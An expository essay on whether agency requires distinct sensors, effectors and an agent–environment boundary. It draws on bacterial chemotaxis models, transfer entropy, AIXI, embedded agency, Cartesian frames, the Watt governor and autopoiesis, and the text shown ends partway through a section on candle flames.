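# Does Agency Require Sensors, Effectors and a Boundary, or Can It Be Defined from a System's Own Dynamics?

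## The question and the concepts it depends on

An agent is, roughly, a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal. Animals are the standard case, but people also apply the word to single cells, robots and sometimes thermostats. Most definitions start by dividing the world into an agent and an environment. The environment influences the agent through sensors, and the agent influences the environment through effectors. Physics instead starts from a state of the whole world and a law for how that state changes. Biologists, physicists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether agency requires a division between agent and environment and, if it does, where that division comes from.

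### A bacterium described twice

*Escherichia coli* finds food by swimming toward higher concentrations of substances such as sugars and amino acids. It alternates between runs, in which it swims roughly straight, and tumbles, in which it turns to a random new heading. *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited* (Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues, 2021) describes the mechanism. Receptors in the cell's membrane bind these attractants, changes in concentration alter the activity of enzymes attached to the receptors (the CheA kinases), and a signalling pathway links these enzymes to the motors that turn the flagella. When the concentration is rising, the cell tends to run for longer, so its random walk drifts up the gradient. This description includes a body and the fluid around it, and the receptors serve as sensors and the flagella as effectors.

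In *A behavior-environment information loop drives sensory navigation*, Chen, Leighton and colleagues (2026) use a much simpler model with four states, in which the cell is either running or tumbling and is heading either up or down the gradient. Tumbles end at rate 1, which sets the unit of time. Runs end at rate $\gamma_u$ when the cell is heading up and at a higher rate $\gamma_d$ when it is heading down. The heading flips at rate $\lambda$ during tumbles and at a slower rate $\alpha\lambda$ during runs. With $\lambda = 1$, $\alpha = 0.1$, $\gamma_u = 1/2$ and $\gamma_d = 2$, the cell spends 39% of its time in the long run running up, 14% running down and 47% tumbling, so on average it climbs the gradient.

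If we replace the names of the four states with the numbers 1 to 4, the table still yields the same proportions and sequences of states, though it has no row for the bacterium and none for the fluid. The names add an account of who does what, but they don't help predict the next state. With the names, the tumble is something the cell does, the change in concentration is something that happens to it, and drifting upward is success. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) states the puzzle in general terms: the same laws hold in a volume of space that contains a human and in one that does not, so what makes the first volume contain an agent?

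The line that the first description draws between the cell and its environment is also less obvious than it looks. A biologist would probably say that the heading belongs to the cell, since it is the orientation of the cell's own body, but Chen and colleagues count it as sensory input. Mattingly and colleagues use as their signal the rate at which (log) concentration changes along the cell's path, which in a static gradient is the steepness of the gradient times the cell's own velocity. *Navigation driven by bidirectional information transmission between sensing and actuation* (Das and ten Wolde, 2026) pairs the input with a variable inside the cell, and treats the motors and the swimming as the link from this variable back to the input. Each choice suits its purpose, but none of them places the line at the cell membrane.

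### Three questions, four kinds of answer

Disputes about agents and environments tend to run together three questions that have separate answers:

1. Does agency need a split, meaning a division of the world's variables into a system and its environment?
2. If it does, does an observer supply the split, or can someone find it in the dynamics?
3. Must the system contain distinct sensors and effectors, parts that can each vary while the other stays fixed?

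One can separate a system from its environment without identifying sensors within it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, divide the world into system and environment but do not divide the system further because, they argue, it may be impossible to distinguish sensors from effectors in some systems.

Existing accounts fall into four groups. Those in the most common group start by assuming a split between the system and its surroundings. In *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism*, Milburn and Shrapnel (2020) begin with an open system that has good physical arguments for its boundary. They require it to have sensors, actuators (their word for effectors), a memory and a learning component, all running on a low-entropy source of energy. They consider the difference between sensors and actuators physical, since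 the world does work on sensors and actuators do work on the world. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) also start from a boundary, but they call the choice of boundary arbitrary. That choice is one of the commitments that make up what they call a reference frame, and they hold that nobody can settle whether a thermostat is an agent without a reference frame. They borrow Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity.

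Other researchers hope to find the split between system and environment. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest trying different splits and timescales and keeping those for which the system has the most semantic information, which is information about the environment that the system needs to keep existing. *Hybrid Life* (Baltieri, Iizuka and colleagues, 2022), a survey of artificial life research, describes a related proposal by David Krakauer and co-authors, who rate a candidate system by how well its past predicts its future.

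Biehl rejects both groups' assumption that an agent is a fixed set of variables. The usual counterexample is the glider in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one local rule. A glider is a small pattern that moves across the grid, so it is made up of different cells at different times. Biehl's candidate agents are therefore patterns spread over space and time.

Finally, some accounts do not split a system into an agent and its environment. The main example is Alex Flint's account of optimising systems, which are whole systems that move from many starting states to a few target states despite disturbance.

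### State spaces and two coins

A system's state space is the set of conditions it can be in. For a coin, this is {heads, tails}. If two coins have state spaces $X$ and $Y$, the state space of the pair is the product $X \times Y$, the set of all combinations {HH, HT, TH, TT}. The sizes multiply, so ten coins have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ joint states.

The dynamics is the rule that takes the state at one time to the state at the next. For example, "Turn the second coin over if the first shows heads" is a deterministic rule. It sends HH to HT and HT to HH, and leaves TH and TT unchanged. A random rule gives each possible next state a probability, $p(x_{t+1}, y_{t+1} \mid x_t, y_t)$.

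A system's degrees of freedom are the variables needed to specify its state. Two coins have separate degrees of freedom, since either can vary while the other stays the same. If the coins are glued together so that they always show the same face, only the states HH and TT remain. The system then has one degree of freedom, and its state space is no longer the product of the two coins' state spaces.

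But the four states of the unglued pair can be described by more than one pair of variables. We could use the first coin and whether the coins match, so that HT becomes "heads, no match". The states are still a product of two two-valued variables, each of which can vary while the other stays fixed. There are three such descriptions (first coin and second coin, first coin and match, second coin and match), so we can't identify the coins from a list of states alone.

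The dynamics can narrow this down. In Chen and colleagues' model, no single jump changes both the movement and the heading. If we replace the heading with a "match" variable, which groups running up with tumbling down, every start or end of a tumble changes two variables at once. Movement and heading are the only pair of two-valued variables that always change one at a time. Anyone could work this out from the numbered table, but the table doesn't show which of the two belongs to the agent. Someone also had to choose changing one at a time as the criterion.

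### Measuring dependence in bits

The accounts that search for a split need a way to say how strongly one part depends on another, and nearly all of them take it from information theory. The basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

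$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Here $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known. Two fair coins tossed separately have 0 bits of mutual information, and the same coins glued together have 1 bit. Mutual information is symmetric, so it cannot show the direction of influence.

Conditional mutual information is what $Y$ reveals about $X$ to someone who already knows a third variable, $Z$:

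$$I(X;Y \mid Z) = H(X \mid Z) - H(X \mid Y,Z)$$

Suppose two fair coins are tossed independently and $Z$ is whether they match. The results have 0 bits of mutual information, but given $Z$, either result determines the other, so their conditional mutual information is 1 bit.

Transfer entropy applies this to time. It is the information that one variable's present gives about another's next state, beyond what the other's own present gives:

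$$T(Y_t \to X_{t+1}) = I(Y_t; X_{t+1} \mid X_t)$$

Suppose someone tosses coin $Y$ at every step and sets coin $X$ to whatever $Y$ showed on the previous step. The transfer entropy from $Y$ to $X$ is 1 bit, and from $X$ to $Y$ it is 0.

Schreiber introduced transfer entropy in *Measuring Information Transfer* because time-delayed mutual information does not distinguish information exchange from shared history. Suppose two coins, $X$ and $Y$, start on the same face, chosen at random, and someone turns both over at every step. The current state of $Y$ predicts the next state of $X$ perfectly, so the delayed mutual information is 1 bit, although neither coin affects the other. The transfer entropy from $Y$ to $X$ is correctly 0, because the current state of $X$ already predicts its next state and $Y$ adds no information.

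A positive transfer entropy can also mislead. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are fair coins, independent at the start, and $X$ next shows heads if the two match now and tails if they don't. The transfer entropy from $Y$ to $X$ is 1 bit, but knowing $Y$ alone doesn't help predict $X$'s next state, because the prediction requires knowing both coins. *Information Flows?* (2015) uses an example with the same values to warn against interpreting transfer entropy as a quantity that travelled from one variable to the other.

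The formula above includes only one step of the past. *A primer on information theory, with applications to neuroscience* (2013) gives the general form, in which the analyst chooses how much of each variable's past to include. Chen and colleagues use one step and find that full histories give qualitatively similar results in their minimal model. But in models with noisy sensing and movement, Das and ten Wolde recover their relation between information and navigation only when they use entire past trajectories.

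### The bacterium again, in bits

With the rates given earlier, the one-step transfer entropy in the four-state model is about 0.16 bits per unit of time from heading to movement and about 0.29 bits from movement to heading. If $\gamma_u$ equals $\gamma_d$, the cell ignores its heading, so the transfer entropy from heading to movement is zero and the cell no longer climbs. If $\alpha$ is 1, the heading flips as often in a run as in a tumble, so the transfer entropy from movement to heading is zero, but the cell still climbs, though less well. Mutual information would not distinguish these cases clearly. Mattingly and colleagues point out that its rate is above zero even for a cell that responds to nothing, because the cell's own swimming produces the signals it meets.

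The split therefore lets us tell a cell that responds to its surroundings from one that merely moves through them. It may also help explain how well the cell climbs. Chen and colleagues compared several quantities as predictors of climbing across the settings of their model. The geometric mean of the two transfer entropies accounted for about 90% of the variation. The rate of entropy production, which measures how much the process dissipates and can be computed from the numbered table without the names, accounted for about 20%. This is decent but limited evidence that the split is useful. Climbing is defined here as time spent running up minus time spent running down, so it already depends on the names.

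Estimates of how much information a bacterium has about its surroundings also depend on whether the boundary is drawn at the cell's surface or at the enzymes inside it called kinases. Mattingly and colleagues estimated that in shallow gradients, a real cell's kinases acquire around 0.01 bits per second about the signal. In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024) later calculated that the random arrival of molecules at the cell's surface would permit at least a hundred times as much in such gradients. The rest is lost to noise in the cell's own signalling.

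### Two senses of "intrinsic"

Authors who want agency to be a property of the system itself usually ask for an intrinsic definition, but "intrinsic" can mean either of two requirements, one much stronger than the other.

The weaker demand is that no one assigns the system a goal from outside. Kolchinsky and Wolpert have this in mind when they criticise the practice, common in economics and game theory, of choosing a utility function and calling information meaningful when it raises utility. They argue that such information has meaning for the scientist who chose the function. They replace utility with continued existence and measure it with a viability function, which gives a number for the degree to which a system still exists at a given time. They usually use the negative of the system's entropy.

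The stronger requirement is that one can compute the property from the law of the whole system alone. The long-run proportions of the four bacterial states meet this requirement because one can calculate them from the numbered table alone. Calculating the transfer entropy from heading to movement also requires specifying which states count as which heading, so it does not qualify. The mutual information between two coins does not qualify either, because calculating it requires the division into coins and also probabilities that a rule like "turn the second coin over if the first shows heads" does not contain.

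Any theory that meets the stronger demand also meets the weaker one, but a theory can meet the weaker one alone. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's own theory is the clearest example. It assigns no goal beyond persistence, but its measures depend on a split between system and environment, a timescale $\tau$ and a starting distribution, which they say the scientist generally chooses. The scientist also chooses the viability function. They defend their choice of function by noting that it applies to any physical system, including rocks, galaxies and humans, while utility functions are made for particular situations. This is a fair reply to the objection that the function introduces a goal from outside, but it does not meet the stronger demand, because the scientist still chooses the function.

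Their suggestion of searching for the best split would bring the theory closer. Someone would still have to choose the measure to maximise, which they leave open, and list the splits to search. The list gets long quickly, since ten coins can be divided into two groups in 511 ways, even without counting variables like "match" that don't belong to any single coin.

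## The case for separate sensors, effectors and internal states

In *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model*, Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia call the definition of an agent by its sensors and effectors the standard notion. They object that definitions of agency tend to rest on intuition and undefined terms, and they start instead from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, who also require an agent to be distinct from its environment and to regulate its interactions by its own norms. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, still uses the standard notion, defining its subject as artificial systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world through continuous feedback.

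### The perception-action loop

We can draw the definition as a loop that runs from environment to sensor to memory to effector and back to the environment. Each arrow stands for a conditional probability:

$$p(s_t \mid e_t),\qquad p(m_t \mid m_{t-1}, s_t),\qquad p(a_t \mid m_t),\qquad p(e_{t+1} \mid e_t, a_t)$$

In a heated room, $e$ is whether the room is cold or warm, $s$ is the thermometer reading, $m$ is what the controller has stored, and $a$ is whether the heater is on. Multiplying the four terms gives the probability of one pass through the loop.

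No arrow runs directly from the environment to the memory, so all the memory's information about the room comes through the sensor. Suppose the room is equally likely to be cold or warm and the thermometer is right 90% of the time. One reading then carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the room, so a memory that started blank can hold at most that much about it afterwards. There is also no direct arrow from the memory to the environment, so two stored states that produce the same heater setting have the same effect on the room.

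A system can have the required connections between environment, sensor and motor and still perceive almost nothing. Aguilera and colleagues use a smaller loop of three units, an environment, a sensor and a motor, with no separate memory. Each unit is at +1 or −1, and its next value is random, with odds that depend on the units feeding into it. The environment feeds the sensor, the sensor feeds the motor and the motor feeds the environment. An extra connection of adjustable strength runs from the motor back to the sensor. With this connection at zero, a sensor at +1 stays there with probability 0.92 if the environment is at +1 and 0.18 if it is at −1. With the connection at 3 and the motor at +1, these probabilities rise to 0.9998 and 0.989. The connection from the environment to the sensor is as strong as before, but the motor now has a much stronger influence on the sensor.

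Aguilera and colleagues also ask where the agent ends in this loop. They use integrated information, which measures how much more a group of units constrains its own past and future than its parts would if separated. When the extra connection is weak, the whole loop scores highest. When it is strong, the sensor and motor together, without the environment, score highest. Near a strength of 1.1, the highest-scoring group changes from one state to the next. They propose that this shifting boundary, rather than a fixed set of labelled parts, marks an agent.

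### AIXI

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's formal model of an ideal agent, has the division built into its definitions. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe it in *Embedded Agency* (2019). At each step $t$ the agent sends out an action $a_t$, and the environment sends back an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. If $h_{t-1}$ is the history of all earlier actions, observations and rewards, then

$$a_t = \pi(h_{t-1}), \qquad (o_t, r_t) = \mu(h_{t-1}, a_t)$$

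where $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ is the environment. AIXI doesn't know which $\mu$ it faces, so it spreads its belief over all computable environments and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

The framework allows any agent $\pi$ to be paired with any environment $\mu$. The environment can affect the agent only through observations and rewards, so it can't damage, copy or rewrite the agent. AIXI is also uncomputable, so it can't be part of any of the computable environments it considers. (Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring later changed the framework so that the environment computes the agent.) AIXI therefore shows what follows from a perfect division between agent and environment, but gives no reason to expect one in a physical system.

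### A physical machine that learns what its actions do

Milburn and Shrapnel, joined by Peter Evans for a revised version in 2023, base the division on physical devices. Their sensors and actuators are both switches with a low-energy and a high-energy state, which noise flips at random. A sensor drops more readily than it rises, so it normally rests in the low state, while an actuator normally rests in the high state. A signal from outside reverses the sensor's bias, so it usually jumps up and takes in energy. An actuator usually drops when it receives a signal from inside the machine, and gives out energy. If a sensor without a signal rises at a tenth of the rate at which it drops, it spends 1/11 of its time in the high state. With that bias, or the opposite bias in an actuator, a signal transfers on average 9/11 of the energy gap between the two states, and the switch fails to respond about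 one time in eleven.

This gives "sensor" and "actuator" a physical meaning, but one that depends on more than the device itself. Milburn and Shrapnel point out in the 2020 version that reversing time exchanges the two rates, which turns each kind of device into the other. They also write that one device is driven from outside and the other from inside, which requires a clear boundary between the agent and the world. The 2023 version counts a system as open when its internal interactions are much stronger than its external ones. It concedes that this depends on the observer's access to the system and on the timescale, since even weak interactions matter in the long run.

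Their worked example is a machine that fires particles at a hill. A power supply keeps the machine away from equilibrium. At each step it fires one particle, with either enough energy to clear the hill or too little. A fast particle escapes and its energy is lost, while a slow one rolls back and a sensor records its return. The machine starts by firing fast particles half the time, and lowers that probability by a fraction $\lambda$ whenever nothing comes back. With $\lambda = 0.1$, each escape multiplies the probability by 0.9, so after twenty escapes it has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.06. The machine has then learned, in their sense, that only slow particles return. They hold that it could not have learned this with sensors alone, because a cause cannot be told from a mere regularity by patterns in sensor records.

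If we ignore errors, the sensor's record in this example is always the exact opposite of the actuator's record of fast particles. In the records alone, neither ever varies without the other, as with the two glued coins. But the sensor still supplies information, because a higher hill would have returned every particle and a lower one none. We can see that the sensor is independent of the actuator only by comparing the actual hill with other possible hills.

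### The argument from separate degrees of freedom

These models assume the division between agent and environment or build it in. Milburn and Shrapnel's remark about a clear boundary hints at an argument that agency requires it:

1. To act is to make a difference to something other than oneself.
2. One thing makes a difference to another only if the two could have varied independently.
3. So an agent and its environment must have separate degrees of freedom.
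4. To act on what it perceives, an agent must also let the environment make a difference to it, so there must be a channel each way.

To establish that sensors and effectors must be distinct, a defender of the standard definition still has to show that two channels require two separate parts.

People sometimes act on themselves, for example when they scratch an arm or do a sum in their heads, which seems to contradict the claim that acting affects something else. The usual reply is that one part acts and another part changes, so the hand is the agent and the arm belongs to its surroundings. This works, but the line between agent and environment then moves from one act to the next. An agent can also make a difference without changing anything. Someone who leans on a door to keep it shut makes a difference because the door would otherwise have opened.

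The claim about independent variation carries most of the weight. It is easy to see the appeal. If two coins are glued together, turning one over just is turning the other over, and it would be odd to say that the first coin acts on the second. But the variation can't be independent at all times, because then nothing could influence anything. It has to be independent at one time, with an effect at the next. Nor does every combination of states need to be possible. Suppose that two coins can't both show tails. The three remaining states don't form a product, but when the second coin shows heads, the first can still show either face. The argument therefore needs only one state $y$ of the environment that can occur alongside two different states of the agent, $x$ and $x'$, such that

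$$p(y_{t+1} \mid x_t = x,\, y_t = y) \neq p(y_{t+1} \mid x_t = x',\, y_t = y)$$

After choosing which variables are $x$ and $y$, one can check this condition from the dynamics, which cover even states that the world may never visit. The choice matters a great deal for the claim that there must be a channel each way. Under the rule "turn the second coin over if the first shows heads", if the variables are the two coins, influence runs only from the first to the second, and the first never changes.

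We can also describe the same four states by the second coin and whether the coins match. The second coin will next show heads exactly when the coins don't match now, and the coins will next match exactly when the second coin shows tails now. Each variable's next value therefore depends entirely on the other variable's current value. If the coins start out fair and independent, the transfer entropy between these variables is 1 bit in both directions. Between the two coins, it was 1 bit in one direction and 0 in the other. The rule for the whole world hasn't changed, but this description contains a perfect loop that the first one lacks.

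The argument shows that an agent needs some division into separate degrees of freedom, but not which one. Having a channel in each direction is also far from enough for agency. Two weights joined by a spring push each other, but few people would call either one an agent.

### The Watt governor

A system can have two channels without having a separate part for each, as James Watt's steam engine governor shows. A steam engine slows down when its load increases, for example when a mill connects another loom, and the governor corrects for this by adjusting the steam. *Homeostasis and Causal Control* (Weinberger, 2025) describes how it works. The engine turns a vertical spindle that carries two arms with heavy balls on the ends. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and the arms rise, and a sleeve linked to the arms partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the arms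 fall and the valve opens.

A worker doing this job would look at the speed, decide what to do and turn the valve. The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the governor famous in cognitive science by pointing out that it has no such stages. It has no module for measuring speed and no separate module for adjusting the steam, because the angle of the arms does both. In the standard equations, where $\theta$ is the arm angle and $\omega$ is the engine speed,

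$$\ddot\theta = n^2\omega^2 \sin\theta\cos\theta - \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta - r\dot\theta, \qquad J\dot\omega = k\cos\theta - F$$

Here $n$ is the gearing between engine and spindle, $g$ is gravity, $l$ is the length of the arms, $r$ is friction, $J$ is the engine's inertia, $k$ is the strength of the valve's effect, and $F$ increases with the load. Engine speed appears in the equation for the arms, and arm angle appears in the equation for the engine.

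The governor meets every condition in the numbered argument. Its arms take time to swing, so they can be at various angles at any given engine speed, and the arms and the engine therefore have separate degrees of freedom. Each also affects the other. But in the perception-action loop, the same pair of arms serves as the sensor, the effector and, through its momentum, a very short memory, so the two channels meet in one variable.

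A governor may not be an agent, but it is still a counterexample to the argument. The premises are about making a difference and responding to one, and the governor does both without separate parts. The view that agents need separate parts therefore requires a different reason.

A closer look at the governor doesn't reveal the missing parts either. The valve and the arms are different pieces of metal, but if the linkage is rigid, the position of the arms determines the position of the valve, as with the glued coins. If the linkage had some play, the valve could move a little while the arms stayed still, and the governor would have an effector with its own degree of freedom, but it would be strange if agency depended on whether a joint was loose. Milburn and Shrapnel's physical criterion doesn't separate the parts here, since the engine does work on the arms and the arms do work on the valve.

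Separating the sensor from the effector, with a memory in between, allows the same reading to lead to different actions. A worker who sees that the engine is running fast can leave the valve alone because the shift is about to end, whereas the governor can't register a speed without moving the valve. This is a good reason to expect separate parts in flexible agents, but it only weakly supports requiring them in all agents.

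Weinberger corrects a common account of the governor in a way that also bears on independent variation. Many authors write that it keeps the engine's speed constant. At equilibrium, however, the equations give

$$\cos\theta = \frac{F}{k}, \qquad \omega^2 = \frac{gk}{l\,n^2F}$$

so a heavier load leaves the engine running somewhat slower with the valve further open. In Weinberger's view the governor's important function is to match the supply of steam to the load, and for this the speed has to vary. If someone held the speed fixed from outside, the arms would stop responding to the load. The obvious way to test whether two things can vary independently is to hold one still and move the other, but here that test destroys the function under study. Independence in the argument's sense is something the parts show when someone takes the loop apart.

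It also depends on timescale. Suppose the engine has such a heavy flywheel that the arms settle almost at once by comparison. As long as the engine is fast enough to lift them, we can then replace $\cos\theta$ with its settled value, $g/(l\,n^2\omega^2)$, and the two equations reduce to one:

$$J\dot\omega = \frac{kg}{l\,n^2\omega^2} - F$$

The arms are still physically present, but over longer times they have no degree of freedom of their own. The equation describes an engine that gets less steam when it runs faster. The arms and the engine are two interacting systems over a fraction of a second, but a single self-regulating system over a minute.

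### Agents made of the same matter as their world

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant object to the standard picture for a different reason. They compare two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, and the game is a function from button presses to pixels. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same kind of parts, she can alter herself, and she has no well-defined input and output channels. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei and AIXI "dualistic" and agents like Emmy "embedded".

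The argument from separate degrees of freedom can still hold when an agent is made of the same kind of matter as its environment, since two copper coins can vary separately. But nothing guarantees that the influences left out of Emmy's loop are absent. Heat, a blow to the head or a cosmic ray can change her memory without passing through her eyes, and her body warms the room whatever she decides. For a physical agent, the loop is an approximation that holds while these side influences stay weak. Channels may also have to form before anything can use them. *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* starts with a grid of cells and local rules, with no body or sensor, and examines whether part of the grid can organise itself into something that senses and reacts.

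Copies cause a deeper problem for the argument that acting requires independent variation. Suppose two robots run the same program and have had the same experiences. Someone can knock one over without touching the other, so their bodies can vary independently. But as long as the programs run correctly, both robots make the same decisions. Demski and Garrabrant note that whether such a robot controls one body or two depends on how it draws the boundary around itself. The argument leaves open whether bodies or decisions have to vary independently.

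The phrase "could have varied" is also harder to apply from the inside. Imagine an agent that can take a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. It knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the ten. If it works out what the five would bring by conditioning on taking it, it gets

$$p(\text{gain} \mid \text{five}) = \frac{p(\text{gain and five})}{p(\text{five})} = \frac{0}{0}$$

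An agent that reasons by proof can do worse and take the five. Suppose it takes the five whenever it finds a proof that taking the five yields 5 and taking the ten yields 0. If it takes the five, then "if I take the ten, I get 0" is true, because in classical logic a conditional is true whenever its first half is false. Löb's theorem, which concerns what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, implies that this circular support is enough for the proof to exist. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the five.

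This is a serious problem for anyone designing such an agent, but less of a problem for the claim about degrees of freedom. An outside observer can change the agent's state in the equations and calculate the result without contradiction. The agent has alternatives in that sense, even if it has no good way to reason about them.

### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, keep a separation between agent and environment but apply it to options. A Cartesian frame over a set of possible worlds $W$ is a triple $(A, E, \cdot)$. $A$ is a set of options for the agent, $E$ is a set of options for the environment, and the dot is a map $A \times E \to W$ that gives the world resulting from each pair. One can write it as a matrix with the agent's options as rows. Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, a set of slides with the same title, uses a person who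 may or may not carry an umbrella on a day that may be wet or sunny:

$$\begin{array}{c|cc} & \text{rain} & \text{sun} \\ \hline \text{umbrella} & ur & us \\ \text{no umbrella} & nr & ns \end{array}$$

The agent can ensure a property of the world if some row contains only worlds with that property, and can prevent it if some row contains no such worlds. It controls the property if it can do both. This agent controls whether it has an umbrella, since it has one in every world in the top row and in none of the worlds in the bottom row.

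The matrix contains no sensor, but observation can still be defined. An agent can observe whether a property holds if, for any two of its options, it has an option that matches the first when the property holds and the second when it doesn't. The umbrella agent can't observe rain, because it has no row for "umbrella if and only if it rains". *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant's first post on the subject, adds that row, with the worlds $ur$ and $ns$, and the opposite row, with $nr$ and $us$. With all four rows, the agent can observe rain. This definition depends only on which options the agent has, not on whether an eye, a barometer or a rigid pair of arms provides them.

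The same four worlds can be arranged in many frames. If we swap the rows and columns, the weather is the agent and the person is its environment. A frame with one row and four columns describes a bystander who can affect nothing, and a frame with four rows and one column describes an agent that decides everything. The rows $(ur, ns)$ and $(nr, us)$ describe an agent that controls whether the umbrella matches the weather, but not the umbrella itself. Ignoring the order of rows and columns, six two-by-two frames use each world exactly once. Each uses two of three variables (umbrella, weather and match), with one chosen by the agent and the other by the environment. The list of worlds gives no reason to prefer one of these frames, which fits Abel and co-authors' view that agency is relative to a reference frame.

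An early theorem of the theory is that an agent can't observe anything it controls. If an agent could both observe and control some property, it would have one option that ensures the property and another that prevents it. Because it can observe the property, it would also have an option that acts like the preventing one when the property holds and like the ensuring one when it doesn't. Under that option, in any environment, the property would hold exactly when it didn't, which is impossible.

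This doesn't rule out the governor, which responds to engine speed and also changes it, because a world in a frame is a whole history. The speed at noon and the speed a second later are separate properties, so the governor can respond to one and affect the other. A greater difficulty is that the governor has only one way of responding to the engine. Its frame therefore has only one row unless an observer adds rows for linkages it might have had, and with one row the governor controls nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues treat the agent's freedom to choose among options as basic, so their theory can't explain where a governor's options, or a person's, come from.

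The separation between options doesn't require separate variables in the worlds themselves. Take two glued coins, with HH and TT as the only worlds, and two people in different rooms who each have a switch. The coins show heads if the switches agree and tails if they don't:

$$\begin{array}{c|cc} & \text{up} & \text{down} \\ \hline \text{up} & HH & TT \\ \text{down} & TT & HH \end{array}$$

This is a proper frame, with two options on each side, but its worlds have only one degree of freedom. A defender of the earlier argument can fairly reply that the description leaves out the switches. Including them again gives the worlds two variables that can vary separately. The same fix works whenever a detailed enough description of the world includes what each side chose.

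Adding detail doesn't always separate the rows. Another example in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* gives the umbrella matrix a third column, in which a meteor hits the Earth before the agent is born. Every row leads to the same world in that column, however much detail is added, because that world contains nobody to carry an umbrella. The frame still gives the agent all its options there, although nothing in that world could have varied to match them.

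## Boundaries that a system produces for itself

Whoever writes down a Cartesian frame chooses which options belong to the agent. Many theoretical biologists think that a living thing produces the boundary between itself and its surroundings, so an observer only has to find it. On this view, agency does require a boundary. In the simplest case the boundary is a physical membrane. More generally, it separates a set of processes that keep one another going from everything outside the set.

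### A cell that makes its own membrane

In the early 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela gave this kind of self-production the name autopoiesis. The usual illustration is a minimal cell. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, describe it as a network of chemical reactions that produces and repairs itself, including the membrane that encloses it. A simple version works like this:

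1. Food molecules enter through the membrane.
2. A catalyst inside the cell turns some of the food into more catalyst.
3. The catalyst turns the rest into fatty molecules, which join the membrane.
4. The membrane stops the catalyst from drifting away, so the reactions can continue.

Both parts wear out, so the cell has to keep replacing them. We can reduce this to three variables, each equal to 1 if something is present and 0 if it is absent: catalyst $c$, membrane $m$ and food $f$. Suppose that the food supply never changes and that each part lasts one step unless the cell remakes it:

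$$c_{t+1} = c_t\, m_t\, f_t, \qquad m_{t+1} = c_t\, f_t, \qquad f_{t+1} = f_t$$

With food present, an intact cell stays intact. If someone removes the membrane, the catalyst leaks away while making a new one, and the new membrane disappears one step later. If someone removes the catalyst, the membrane disappears at the next step.

The catalyst and the membrane depend on each other and on the food, which does not depend on them. The mutual dependence between catalyst and membrane is organisational closure, in which a system's processes produce and maintain one another, including whatever bounds the system. The cell must still exchange matter and energy with its surroundings to stay alive.

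Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* calls a stricter version "closure of constraints". Constraints are the parts of a system that channel other processes, as an enzyme speeds up one reaction rather than another. A system has this closure if its constraints form a network that produces and maintains itself.

### Individuality, asymmetry and normativity

Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent must meet three conditions, and they motivate each with cases that seem to lack it.

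Individuality means that a system distinguishes itself from its surroundings. A gas in a container does not meet this condition, because the container determines where the gas ends. A desk, a lamp and a pen may form a "workplace", but only because someone finds it convenient to group them. Gravity holds a planetary system together, but astronomers decide by convention what belongs to it.

Interactional asymmetry means that the system is a source of its interaction with the environment and doesn't merely undergo it. This is hard to define by either energy use or timing. Energy use would work for a cell, which uses energy to pump ions across its membrane and none when water floods in and bursts it. But gliding is something a bird does, even though the wind supplies most of the energy. A statistical test of whether changes in the system come before changes in the environment would hardly distinguish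 a person who dives off a cliff from one who falls, because their paths are nearly the same after the first instant.

Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define asymmetry as control over the conditions of the interaction. If $S$ is the state of the agent and $E$ the state of the environment, then

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S)$$

Here $Q$ stands for all the conditions on the interaction, and $p$ for those the agent can change. The first two equations treat agent and environment alike. The third applies only during some interval $T$ and includes the agent's state but not the environment's. Before the dive, the diver's muscles change $p$ from the conditions of standing on rock to those of falling freely.

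Normativity means that a system regulates its interactions according to a norm of its own, so that it can succeed or fail. Parkinson's tremors come from a person's own body, but they aren't actions because they don't serve any such norm. A planet's orbit isn't an action either, because the planet can't fail to follow the law of gravity. When a cat warms her kitten, the warming satisfies a norm that comes from the kitten's body, but the kitten isn't the agent because its mother is doing the warming.

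The minimal cell has norms because it can die. Some conditions let its network continue and others end it, so the cell has to do certain things to survive, whether or not anyone is judging it. Barandiaran and colleagues combine these ideas by defining an agent as a network in which every process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down in isolation. The network must also change the conditions of its interaction with the environment in ways that help maintain some of its own processes. These processes need not be chemical, so a network of habits or of patterns of brain activity could qualify.

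### A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a bacterium

A candle flame comes close to satisfying the first part of this definition. Its heat melts the wax, the liquid wax climbs the wick and evaporates, and the burning vapour gives off the heat. Each process depends on another. The flame fails to count as an individual only under the stricter requirement of closure of constraints, because it consumes the wick that channels the wax and does not produce a new one. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) exclude flames for this reason in *A Matter of Time*.

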